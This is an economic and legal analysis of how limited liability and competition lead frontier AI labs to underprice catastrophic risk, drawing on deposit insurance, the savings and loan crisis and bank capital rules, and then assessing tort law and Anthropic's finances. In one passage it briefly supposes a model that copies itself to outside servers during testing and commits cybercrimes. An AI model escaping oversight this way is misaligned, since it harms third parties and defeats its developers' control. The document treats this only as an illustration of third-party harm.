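# Competitive pressure to underprice catastrophic risk in frontier AI deployment

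## What does it mean to underprice a catastrophic risk?

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that develops and sells the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or disable a power grid, and a model might also do great damage that nobody intended. These are tail risks, which are small chances of very large losses. If one occurred, the lab responsible would pay for some of the damage, but most of the rest would fall on the state, insurers and people who had never bought anything from the lab.

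A risk is underpriced when its expected harm to society exceeds what the party creating it expects to lose. Safety takes money and time, so a lab that skips a test, releases a model a month early or drops a restriction that irritates customers can offer a cheaper or better product, while others may bear the harm if something goes wrong. Rivals then have a reason to do the same.

### Expected loss, and what a firm can lose

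Economists usually value an uncertain loss by multiplying its size by its probability. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about averages, treats this as a certain cost of $10,000.

The best amount of risk is rarely zero, because precautions also cost something. In another of Shavell's examples, an accident would do harm of 100, and the party that might cause it can take no, moderate or high care. Moderate care is best for society here because it has the lowest sum of the cost of care plus the expected harm. The last column of the table is for a firm that would have to pay for any accident but has only 30 to lose.

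| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Total cost to a firm with 30 to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 4.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 6 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 8.4 |

That firm takes no care, because moderate care would cost it 3 and cut its own expected payment by only 1.5. It would benefit from moderate care only if it had more than 60 to lose.

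A judgment-proof firm owns too little to pay for all the harm for which a court could hold it liable. Victims can't pursue its owners for the rest, because under limited liability shareholders can lose only what they invested. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which set out the theory, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. As a result, firms take too little care and enter dangerous businesses that they would avoid if they had to cover the losses. Shavell's example of the second effect is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

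The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a frontier lab. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do and *A* the most the lab can lose. Society's expected loss is *pH*. The lab's is *pA*. The underpriced part is the difference:

*p*(*H* − *A*)

Suppose that *p* is 1 percent a year, *H* is $1 trillion and *A* is $100 billion. Society then expects to lose $10 billion a year and the lab expects to lose $1 billion, so the lab does not bear the other $9 billion. The probability is only an illustration, but the harm can be compared with real disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. *H* is eight times the first figure and a sixteenth of the second.

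The gap distorts decisions about safety. A safety measure might cost $2 billion a year and halve the probability of catastrophe. It would save society $5 billion a year in expected harm but save the lab only $500 million, so a lab that considers only its own costs would not buy it. A measure that instead halved the harm, from $1 trillion to $500 billion, would be worth just as much to society but nothing to the lab, which would still lose its whole $100 billion in a catastrophe. Containment and emergency planning are therefore even harder to justify to shareholders than prevention.

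The formula also overstates the lab's expected cost, because it assumes that a court would certainly make the lab pay. After an engineered epidemic, investigators might never establish which model had helped. If the chance of liability is one half, the lab's expected cost falls to $500 million and the unpriced part rises to $9.5 billion. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the textbook answer, which is to raise damages in proportion, so that courts award double where injurers escape half the time. This works only if the firm can pay double. If a $1 trillion judgment would already take everything the firm has, raising it to $2 trillion makes no difference to the firm.

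The legal rule also matters. The formula describes strict liability, under which a firm pays for whatever harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require moderate care, then with the numbers in the table, a firm with 30 to lose would take it, because spending 3 on precautions spares it an expected payment of 4.5. Negligence law can thus make even a fairly poor firm careful. But victims then bear all of the remaining expected harm of 10, so the firm has no reason to do less of the dangerous activity. Negligence law also requires courts to know what proper care is, which is hard for a technology whose safety standards are still changing.

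### What counts as something to lose

*A* has two main parts, capital and franchise value. Capital is the part of a firm's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before creditors or the public do. It may be tied up in data centers rather than held as cash. Franchise value is the future profits the firm would lose if it failed. A lab with $40 billion of capital and $60 billion of franchise value has $100 billion to lose, and its owners should weigh risks accordingly. Victims of a disaster it caused might collect far less, because much of the franchise value would vanish if staff and customers left afterward.

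Franchise value can make a firm more or less careful, depending on how the firm is most likely to fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail through either a ruinous accident or poor profits. If the accident is the greater threat, owners who want to keep their future profits may take more care than society needs. If poor profits are the greater threat, owners take less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would lead them to take, since every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Trout thinks AI startups are mostly in the second position, because they seem more likely to fail by falling behind competitors than by causing a catastrophe.

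Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Insurance can cause it, and so can implicit government backing, which is the expectation that the state will rescue a firm or pay its victims even though no law promises this. Trout points out that governments cannot credibly refuse relief after a major disaster and often fail to charge for it in advance. Friedman goes further and treats judgment-proofness itself as a form of moral hazard, in which the public is like an insurer that collects no premium.

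### Customers and strangers

Some of a lab's mistakes lose it business. If a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's systems, the client can sue, leave, or demand a lower price. Shavell argues in *Liability for Accidents* that customers who fully understand a product's dangers will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller the right incentive even without liability law. Real customers know less than that, so this incentive is only partial, but it still exists. Trout observes that labs have every reason to stop their models from inventing facts, because a lab that succeeded would gain a large commercial advantage.

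Almost no such correction applies to third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither sell nor buy the product. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to outside servers while still in testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Because the victims were not customers, they could not cancel a contract or negotiate a price.

Customers may be among the victims, but this gives them little reason to pay more for a safer model. The expected loss of $10 billion a year in the example above comes to about $30 per person when spread over the population of the United States, and each person bears that loss whichever lab they buy from. A buyer who switches to a riskier, cheaper model keeps the whole discount and increases their own risk only negligibly.

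Concern for reputation might discourage some of the risk-taking that prices do not. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Trout recounts, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Such a backlash is a weak deterrent for a single firm, because its careful competitors share the punishment.

### Three reasons for a low price

A lab may give too little weight to a tail risk because it will not pay for the harm, because it underestimates the odds, or because it knows the odds but fears losing to its rivals. All three can apply to one lab at once, but they call for different remedies.

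When a lab would not pay for all the harm it causes, the remedy is to make it pay for more of it. A capital requirement, which sets the minimum capital a firm must have, does this by raising *A*. Compulsory insurance turns the distant loss into a yearly premium, and pooled liability makes other labs cover what the responsible one cannot. Another option is a tax on expected harm, which Shavell notes does not depend on the firm being rich. The lab in the example would owe $10 billion a year, whereas full liability would require it to find $1 trillion after the event. Voluntary insurance will not close the gap, because part of the premium for full cover would go toward losses that the buyer could otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's 1986 example, that part is seven-tenths.

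These remedies have drawbacks. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that asset requirements may exclude firms merely for being small, and that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when insurers cannot observe how careful their clients are. Direct safety regulation avoids both problems but needs a regulator who understands the technology. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI catastrophes, the firm's limited ability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit both favor regulation. The labs' knowledge favors liability, since they understand their models better than any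 official.

A lab can also underprice a risk by misjudging its probability, and more capital does not fix that. Tony Hayward, the chief executive of BP at the time of its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, called such an event a "one-in-a-million chance". A lab that believed the same about the trillion-dollar catastrophe would price the risk at $1 million a year instead of $10 billion, even if it had the full trillion to lose. *On Tail Risk and Winners Curse*, by the economist Sethi (2010), grants that people are bad at estimating rare events but argues that selection matters more. The most optimistic firms take the largest risks, just as the most optimistic bidder wins an auction and overpays. Because the disaster may be years away, these firms can do unusually well in the meantime. The remedy is for someone other than the lab, such as an insurer, a regulator or an independent tester,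 to estimate the odds and set the charge. A capital requirement would help here only if it were based on an outside estimate of the risk.

Fear of rivals can lead a lab to run a risk that it has priced correctly. Suppose a delay for further testing would cut expected harm by $5 billion but hand $8 billion of profit to competitors. Even a lab that would pay for every dollar of harm would release the model. Yet most of the $8 billion is not a loss to society, since customers buy from someone else. Strictly speaking, the risk is not underpriced, because the lab expects to bear the cost, but the lab still releases its product too early or sells it too cheaply. If competitors' models are just as dangerous, the lab may also conclude that holding back would achieve nothing. Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, reasoned this way in remarks that Friedman quotes. Having decided that advanced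 AI and humanoid robots were coming with or without him, Musk preferred to be "a participant" rather than "a spectator".

A rule that binds every competitor at once, such as a common testing period or a minimum safety standard, would help here. A charge might not be enough. Trout argues that fairly priced premiums would leave racing firms with the same trade-off, and that minimum asset requirements would not change the advantage of being first. Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if the companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident.

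Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, concludes from this and from the labs' finances that the judgment-proof problem is not the industry's main distortion. The conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion, which Trout chose because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. If a loss reached $1 trillion, a lab with $100 billion could not pay for nine-tenths of it. In a later report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) place losses on that scale outside the ordinary insurance market. They expect the world to need purpose-built institutions, possibly including government backstops, for biological weapons, collapsing infrastructure or loss of control over a model. They also call the risk from AI agents "largely unpriced", by which they mean mainly that insurers carry it inside existing policies without charging for it.

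Underpricing may not win customers. If every lab leaves out the same $9 billion, none gains on the others, and a lab that saves money by taking more risk may keep it as profit instead of cutting its prices. The questions to settle are whether a frontier lab can take market share from its rivals by running tail risks that its price does not cover, and whether rules modeled on bank capital requirements would stop it. Banks are the natural place to start, because deposit insurance long let them borrow at rates that reflected little of the risk they took.

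## How did underpriced deposit insurance and thin capital let risky banks win business?

Deposit insurance is a promise to repay depositors if their bank fails. The United States created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933 to insure deposits nationwide, after about 9,000 banks, some 30 percent of the total, had failed in the panics of the early 1930s. The St. Louis Fed's *Deposit Insurance Reform* recounts that banking panics then stopped and almost no insured institution failed until the 1980s. Depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to join a run on their bank, but they also have little reason to care what the bank does with the money.

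Uninsured depositors demand more interest from a risky bank or take their savings elsewhere, so taking risks raises the bank's funding costs. Deposit insurance removes that extra cost, and for decades the insurer's premium did not replace it. Until 1993, every insured American bank paid the same premium rate per dollar of deposits, whether it bought government bonds or lent to speculative property developers.

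### The owners' option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, whatever it is worth at the time. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that deposit insurance amounts to a put option on the bank's assets, held by its owners. If the assets are worth less than the bank owes its depositors, the owners can walk away and leave the assets to the insurer, which repays the depositors in full. Let *V* be the value of the assets and *D* the insured deposits. The insurer then pays

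max(*D* − *V*, 0)

which is the shortfall if there is one and nothing otherwise. The owners get max(*V* − *D*, 0), which equals *V* − *D* plus the insurer's payment. Each dollar that the insurer expects to pay out is therefore worth a dollar to the owners.

In this example, which ignores interest, a bank has assets of 100 and insured deposits of 95. Safe loans would leave its assets worth 100 at the end of the year. A gamble would leave them worth 110 or 80, with equal chance, for an average loss of 5. The table compares the two choices for this bank and for one with deposits of only 80.

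| Deposits | Loan book | Owners expect | Insurer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | Safe | 5 | 0 |
| 95 | Gamble | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 80 | Safe | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | Gamble | 15 | 0 |

The bank has 95 of deposits and 5 of its owners' capital. If the gamble succeeds, the owners make 15. If it fails, they lose only their 5, and the insurer covers the remaining 15. They therefore prefer the gamble even though it is a bad investment. With 20 of capital, they would bear the whole loss and would prefer the safe loans. Their preference switches at 10 of capital.

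A flat premium has no effect on this choice, because the owners pay it either way. Charging 7.5 for the gamble and nothing for the safe book would make the safe book the better choice, since the owners would then expect nothing from the gamble and 5 from the safe book. But the insurer would have to know which loans the bank was making.

Capital of 20 is enough here only because the gamble can lose no more than 20. Suppose a different gamble pays 102 with a probability of 95 percent and zero with a probability of 5 percent. It loses 3.1 on average, but a bank with 20 of capital would still take it, because its owners expect 20.9 from the gamble and 20 from the safe loans. They would prefer the safe loans only if the bank had more than 38 of capital. A capital requirement that discourages ordinary risks can thus leave tail risks attractive, which matters more for a frontier lab than for most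 banks.

Merton's formula prices the guarantee when assets can end at any value rather than one of two. It adapts Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's method for pricing stock options. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, the main inputs are the value of the underlying assets and their volatility, meaning how widely that value swings. For a bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 95, a year's guarantee is worth about 0.39 if volatility is 5 percent a year. Doubling the volatility to 10 percent raises that to about 1.89, nearly five times as much. Cutting deposits to 80 at the higher volatility lowers it to 0.04. The subsidy from a flat premium is therefore largest for banks that combine risky assets with thin capital.

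### How a gambling bank outbids a careful one

Besides making the owners richer, the subsidy can help a bank win customers. Suppose the gambling bank offers its depositors 5 in extra interest, so that it owes them 100. Suppose the insurer covers the interest too. The owners get 10 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, so they still expect 5, as much as the owners of a careful bank that pays no extra interest. A careful bank that matched the offer would have assets of 100, owe 100 and make no profit.

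Depositors are safe at both banks, so they choose the one that pays more interest. The insurer's expected cost rises to 10, of which half goes to the depositors and half covers the value that the gamble destroys.

Without insurance the offer would fail. Depositors in the gambling bank would get only 80 if its bet went wrong. To get 95 on average, they would need 110 if it succeeded, which would leave the owners with nothing.

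Risky firms have this advantage only if their customers do not mind the risk. Insured depositors do not mind because the insurer covers their losses. Buyers of AI models also have little reason to mind, since their choice of lab barely changes their own risk.

### State deposit insurance before 1933

Eight American states set up deposit insurance between 1907 and 1917, which lets researchers compare insured and uninsured banks in the same towns. The schemes covered state-chartered banks and excluded national banks, which held federal charters. Each member paid a small yearly charge into a common fund that the state did not guarantee.

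*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) uses 65,730 observations of individual banks from 1900 to 1920. It compares changes at insured banks in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota with changes at national banks in the same states, which faced the same local economy, and at uninsured state banks nearby, which held similar charters. This design removes the effect of a good harvest that helped every bank in a state, and of any trend that favored state banks throughout the region.

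Insured banks took business from their neighbors. By 1920, according to the model, insured banks' deposits had grown by 15.6 percent and their loans by 25.2 percent, while national banks in the same states had lost 13.8 percent of their deposits. The insured banks also became riskier. Relative to the comparison groups, insurance reduced their cash as a share of assets by 3.5 percentage points and their capital by 2.6 points. Small and young banks changed the most.

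Depositors at insured banks largely stopped monitoring risk. Among uninsured banks, deposits flowed toward those with more capital and away from those that had lent heavily or owned a lot of foreclosed property. Among insured banks, these factors made almost no difference, although depositors still slightly preferred banks with more capital.

The timing supports the conclusion that insurance caused these changes. Nebraska and South Dakota passed laws in 1909 that did not take effect, and working schemes began only in 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. In both states, deposits at state banks rose sharply relative to those at national banks after the schemes began, not after the first laws passed. Results were similar for banks in counties along the borders between insured and uninsured states.

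However, the effect depended heavily on crop prices, which almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because of the First World War. Insured banks lent to farmers who were expanding. When Calomiris and Jaremski allowed the effect of insurance to vary with local crop values, the part that did not depend on the boom fell from 30.8 percent of deposits to 10.9 percent and was no longer statistically significant. A subsidy for risk can look harmless for years if there are few profitable risks to take. Felipe Aldunate also found that insured banks gained deposits, but he found no increase in risk or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to his smaller sample, which used only one year before insurance and one year after.

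Crop prices collapsed after 1920, and all of the schemes suspended operations during the decade. Depositors lost money in every state but Texas. Sound banks had already been leaving by switching to national charters, which took away money the funds needed to pay claims. In Kansas, where membership was voluntary, banks that stayed out had capital of about 17 percent of assets in 1920, against 13 percent for members. The effects of insurance on deposits, lending and cash were also weaker in Kansas than in the two states that made membership compulsory. An insurance pool that charges all members the same rate thus tends to lose its careful members, or to make them subsidize the careless ones if they cannot leave.

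The study has no direct evidence on whether insured banks won deposits by offering higher rates, because banks of the period did not report the interest they paid. They may have won some deposits simply because depositors valued the guarantee. The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s does provide evidence on rates.

### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations used deposits to make home loans. A federal fund similar to the FDIC insured most of the associations. Their trouble began with rising interest rates rather than reckless lending. They had made long-term mortgages at fixed rates, so when market rates soared around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than they earned from borrowers. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the industry's capital, excluding intangible assets, fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5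 percent in 1982. By then, 415 associations with $220 billion in assets were insolvent. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only $6.3 billion.

The government let weak savings and loan associations stay open. Regulators reduced the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1982, and they relaxed the accounting rules so that weak associations appeared stronger. They also based the requirement on average deposits over five years, which helped fast-growing associations, and they gave new associations 20 years to reach the full amount. As a result, an investor could start an association with $2 million and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year. Meanwhile, Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and allowed much riskier lending. The economist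 David Pyle observed that bank deregulation had given insured institutions more opportunity to exploit the incentives for risk that deposit insurance already created.

An insolvent bank has an even stronger reason to gamble than the thinly capitalized one in the table. If it has assets of 90 and deposits of 95, its owners get nothing from safe loans. Any gamble that might bring the assets above 95 is worth taking for the owners, however poor the odds, because the insurer bears any further loss.

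The associations grew quickly, especially those willing to pay higher rates for deposits. Between 1982 and 1985 the industry's assets rose by 56 percent, more than twice the rate at commercial and savings banks. Empire Savings and Loan, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years and failed in 1984. Empire and other Texas associations paid about one percentage point more than commercial banks on certificates of deposit. Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean, whose research the FDIC cites, found that associations with less capital paid more even for fully insured deposits. Those depositors faced no risk, so the higher rate could not have been compensation for it. The researchers attributed it to moral hazard.

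Careful competitors also had to pay more for deposits. In Texas, even well-capitalized banks paid at least half a percentage point extra to keep their deposits, a surcharge bankers called the Texas premium. The premium peaked in 1987 and fell after regulators began replacing the expensive deposits and closing or merging insolvent associations. By the end of 1989, Texas banks paid only 0.08 points more than banks elsewhere. This decline is the clearest evidence that the risky institutions had been driving up their rivals' costs.

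They also made it harder for rivals to refuse bad loans. The associations lent property developers the full value of a project, often adding the interest and fees to the loan so that the borrower paid nothing at first. Borrowers could make banks and associations bid against each other, and banks began to copy the associations' easier terms. Hugh McColl, who ran the bank NCNB, pointed out that a prudent lender could still lose money if a careless lender nearby financed too many buildings and rents collapsed.

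State governments also competed. After many of California's largest associations switched to federal charters, the state allowed those that kept state charters to invest without limit in real estate. Other states passed similar laws, partly to keep the fees they collected from the institutions they supervised.

Cleaning up the savings and loan crisis cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Fraud, inexperienced managers, weak supervision and a collapse in property prices contributed to the losses along with deposit insurance. The FDIC concludes that commercial banks would have had their own crises in the 1980s even without competition from savings and loan associations. Comparing the associations with mutual savings banks helps separate these causes, because high interest rates had hurt both in much the same way and the FDIC insured the savings banks on similar terms.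 But the FDIC had the money to close the worst savings banks and controlled the others more tightly, and its losses were far smaller. Deposit insurance was most dangerous when regulators also let institutions with no capital keep growing.

### Did competition make banks reckless?

Flat-rate insurance had existed since the 1930s, so it cannot by itself explain why serious trouble began only in the 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that rising competition had reduced banks' franchise value. Regulators had long limited the interest banks could pay and where they could open branches. These limits made a bank license valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. As the limits loosened, owners had less to lose if their bank failed.

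Suppose the bank with deposits of 95 in the numerical example also has a franchise worth 8, which its owners keep only if it survives. Playing safe is now worth 13 to them, and gambling is worth 11.5 because it carries an even chance of losing the franchise. If competition reduces the franchise to 3, playing safe is worth 8 and gambling 9, so the owners switch to gambling even though the loans, capital and insurance haven't changed.

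Keeley tested the idea on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, using the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets as a sign of its franchise value. Banks with a higher ratio had more capital and paid less interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, which suggests that investors thought them safer. But a bank's market price reflects everything investors value about it, so a well-run bank might have both a high price and low risk without the first having caused the second.

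*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) challenged the theory that competition makes banks take more risk. Earlier models covered competition for deposits and treated loan risk as the bank's choice. But borrowers also choose how much risk to take, and a bank with little competition can charge them more.

Suppose a developer borrows 100 and can build either a safe project that returns 115 or a risky one that returns 125 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the developer owes 104, the safe project leaves a profit of 11 and the risky one an average of 10.5. If a bank with market power raises the debt to 108, the safe project leaves 7 and the risky one 8.5. The higher rate pushes the developer into the risky project, so the bank is more likely to lose its money. More competition among lenders would lower the rate and make the loans safer. Boyd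 and de Nicoló also reviewed the empirical research and judged its results "mixed".

*Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* replies that if borrowers become safer, a bank can lend to riskier ones instead. It may end up with more risk than before, because competition has also reduced its franchise value. In the model of *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner profits can make a bank choose safer loans because it is closer to failure, but they also make banks less stable overall. A study that measures only how prudently banks lend, or only how likely they are to fail, may therefore miss how competition affects the other.

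Later data have not settled the dispute. *Bank Risk Taking* finds that American banks with more market power over depositors take significantly less credit risk, as Keeley's account predicts. But in a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) finds that those with more franchise value had less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. De Nicolò also found that government guarantees raise franchise value as it is usually measured, which may help explain the result. Owners who expect a rescue may not think that taking risks endangers this part of the franchise's value.

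The evidence on competition in general is therefore weak support for an argument about frontier labs. The evidence that a subsidy for risk can win market share is stronger, because it comes from customers who moved their money and rivals who had to pay more. Regulation may explain some of the disagreement about competition's effects. VoxEU's *Bank competition and stability* argues that these effects differ between countries partly because capital requirements should limit how much risk banks can take when a fall in their franchise value tempts them to take more. This works only if the requirements rise with the risks that banks actually take.

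### Capital rules before 2008

In 1988 banking regulators from the leading economies agreed on the Basel Accord, a common capital standard. It required international banks to have capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, with the value of each asset multiplied by a risk weight. The weights determined how much of each asset a bank could hold for each dollar its owners put in.

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital needed per $100 | Assets that $8 of capital could support |
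|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate loan | 100% | $8.00 | $100 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $4.00 | $200 |
| Private mortgage security with a top credit rating (United States, from 2002) | 20% | $1.60 | $500 |
| Government bond of a rich country | 0% | $0 | No limit |

A bank could grow fivefold without raising new capital by replacing corporate loans with top-rated mortgage securities. Its official capital ratio would still be 8 percent, but its capital would fall to 1.6 percent of its total assets, so a 1.6 percent drop in the value of the securities would wipe out that capital.

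Low risk weights also let lenders charge less. Suppose a bank's owners want 15 percent a year on their capital and the bank can borrow at 5 percent. Each dollar of capital then costs the bank 10 cents a year more than a dollar of debt. Holding $100 of mortgages directly requires $4 of capital, which adds 40 cents to the yearly cost. Holding $100 of top-rated securities made from similar mortgages requires $1.60, which adds 16 cents. A lender that sold its loans to buyers of these securities could therefore charge homeowners up to about a quarter of a percentage point less than one that kept its loans.

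Within each category the capital charge was flat, like the old insurance premium. A mortgage to a borrower with a poor record paid more interest than one to a borrower with a good record but required no more capital, provided both met the basic conditions. The accord also required no capital for lending commitments of less than a year. Banks could set up separate companies to hold mortgage securities and promise to refinance those companies if other lenders withdrew. This reduced or avoided the capital charge but left the banks with much of the risk. A revised accord later let large banks use their own risk models to set some of the weights.

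In 2007 and 2008 many top-rated mortgage securities lost far more than 1.6 percent of their market value, and American and European governments rescued banks. American commercial banks had also faced a limit on total assets relative to capital, regardless of risk weights. Most large European banks had no such limit, so they had more room to add assets with low weights. Many bankers trusted the ratings as much as regulators did, and some kept securities that their banks could have sold, so the low weights do not prove that bankers knowingly gambled with public money.

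## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe today?

When an insured American bank fails, an insurance fund repays its depositors without their having to sue anyone. Victims of an AI catastrophe have no similar fund. They would have to persuade a court that a lab was responsible and then compete with the lab's other creditors for its assets.

Two hypothetical losses show how much of the damage the available money would cover. In both, criminals use a frontier lab's model to attack hospitals, factories and power companies. The first attack causes $20 billion of damage, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and the second causes $1 trillion.

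### What victims would have to prove

Tort law governs compensation for wrongful harm, and in the United States it comes mainly from state courts. To win a negligence case against an AI lab, a victim must show that the lab owed a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

To decide whether the lab was careless, a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done. A lab that skipped a test its rivals ran would struggle to defend itself, but copying its rivals would not guarantee that it escaped liability. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked radios that could have warned of a storm, even though few tugs carried them.

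Causation would be harder to prove. The lab could argue that the attackers would otherwise have used a rival's model, or that the criminals' decision broke the link between the lab's conduct and the harm. The second argument is weak if the crime was foreseeable, and labs have written a good deal about the risks they foresee. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a disaster arose from many companies' AI agents interacting, Trout thinks developers would probably escape liability for much of the harm unless the law changed.

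The lab would not be legally liable for many of the losses. Most states do not let people recover financial losses from a careless stranger unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. In a power outage, a patient whose ventilator stopped could sue, but a shop that lost a week's sales probably could not. If lost sales made up $12 billion of the $20 billion, the lab would owe at most $8 billion, however rich it was.

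Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts apply it to some product defects, but they have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit over a Character.AI chatbot go forward. Even where product liability applies, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they should extend this rule to some advanced AI, which would go considerably beyond current law.

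### What state, European and federal law would change

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue, but both may help them in court, because a lab that broke its own published safety plan would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

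European victims will soon have a stronger claim. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either too hard to prove. The revised directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical products at €70 million or more.

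But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to personal property and lost data. The factories in the example would have to rely on national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. Under the AI Act, regulators can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, but that money does not go to victims.

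The main uncertainty in Washington is whether a federal law would displace state liability. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, a government power to block releases, and an override of state AI laws, but had not published a text.

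A federal law overriding state AI laws would not necessarily end ordinary negligence suits, which rest on rules that apply to everyone. In a similar case in 2002, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state boating laws and regulations did not bar injury suits. In 2008, however, it held that federal approval of a medical device barred most suits over the device's safety, because the statute displaced state "requirements". If Congress gave the government power to block unsafe models, labs might argue that suits over models it had allowed should be barred too. A sentence in the law preserving state injury claims could matter more to victims than the new duty of care, especially if only the government could enforce that duty.

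Other proposals would expand liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had pitched its own bill. Until Congress passes legislation, state tort law determines most of what an American victim could recover.

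### What the labs own and owe

Anthropic is the easiest lab to assess because it had to disclose its finances before its shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at $131 billion. The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who had also planned to sell. Anthropic would have had roughly $200 billion, minus whatever it had spent since the summer.

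Anthropic's market value is far larger. The company began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Its shares opened 34 percent above the offering price, which briefly made it worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

Anthropic has also promised to buy or lease hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Tully puts the total at $630 billion, including $441 billion (70 percent) that Anthropic cannot cancel. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a total of up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business account for at least $390 billion of the commitments.

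Some of these promises are easier to get out of than they look. According to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could cancel on 90 days' notice. In a bankruptcy, SpaceX might therefore claim about $3.75 billion instead of the full remaining price. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. After a catastrophe, Anthropic's revenue could therefore collapse while its largest bills continued.

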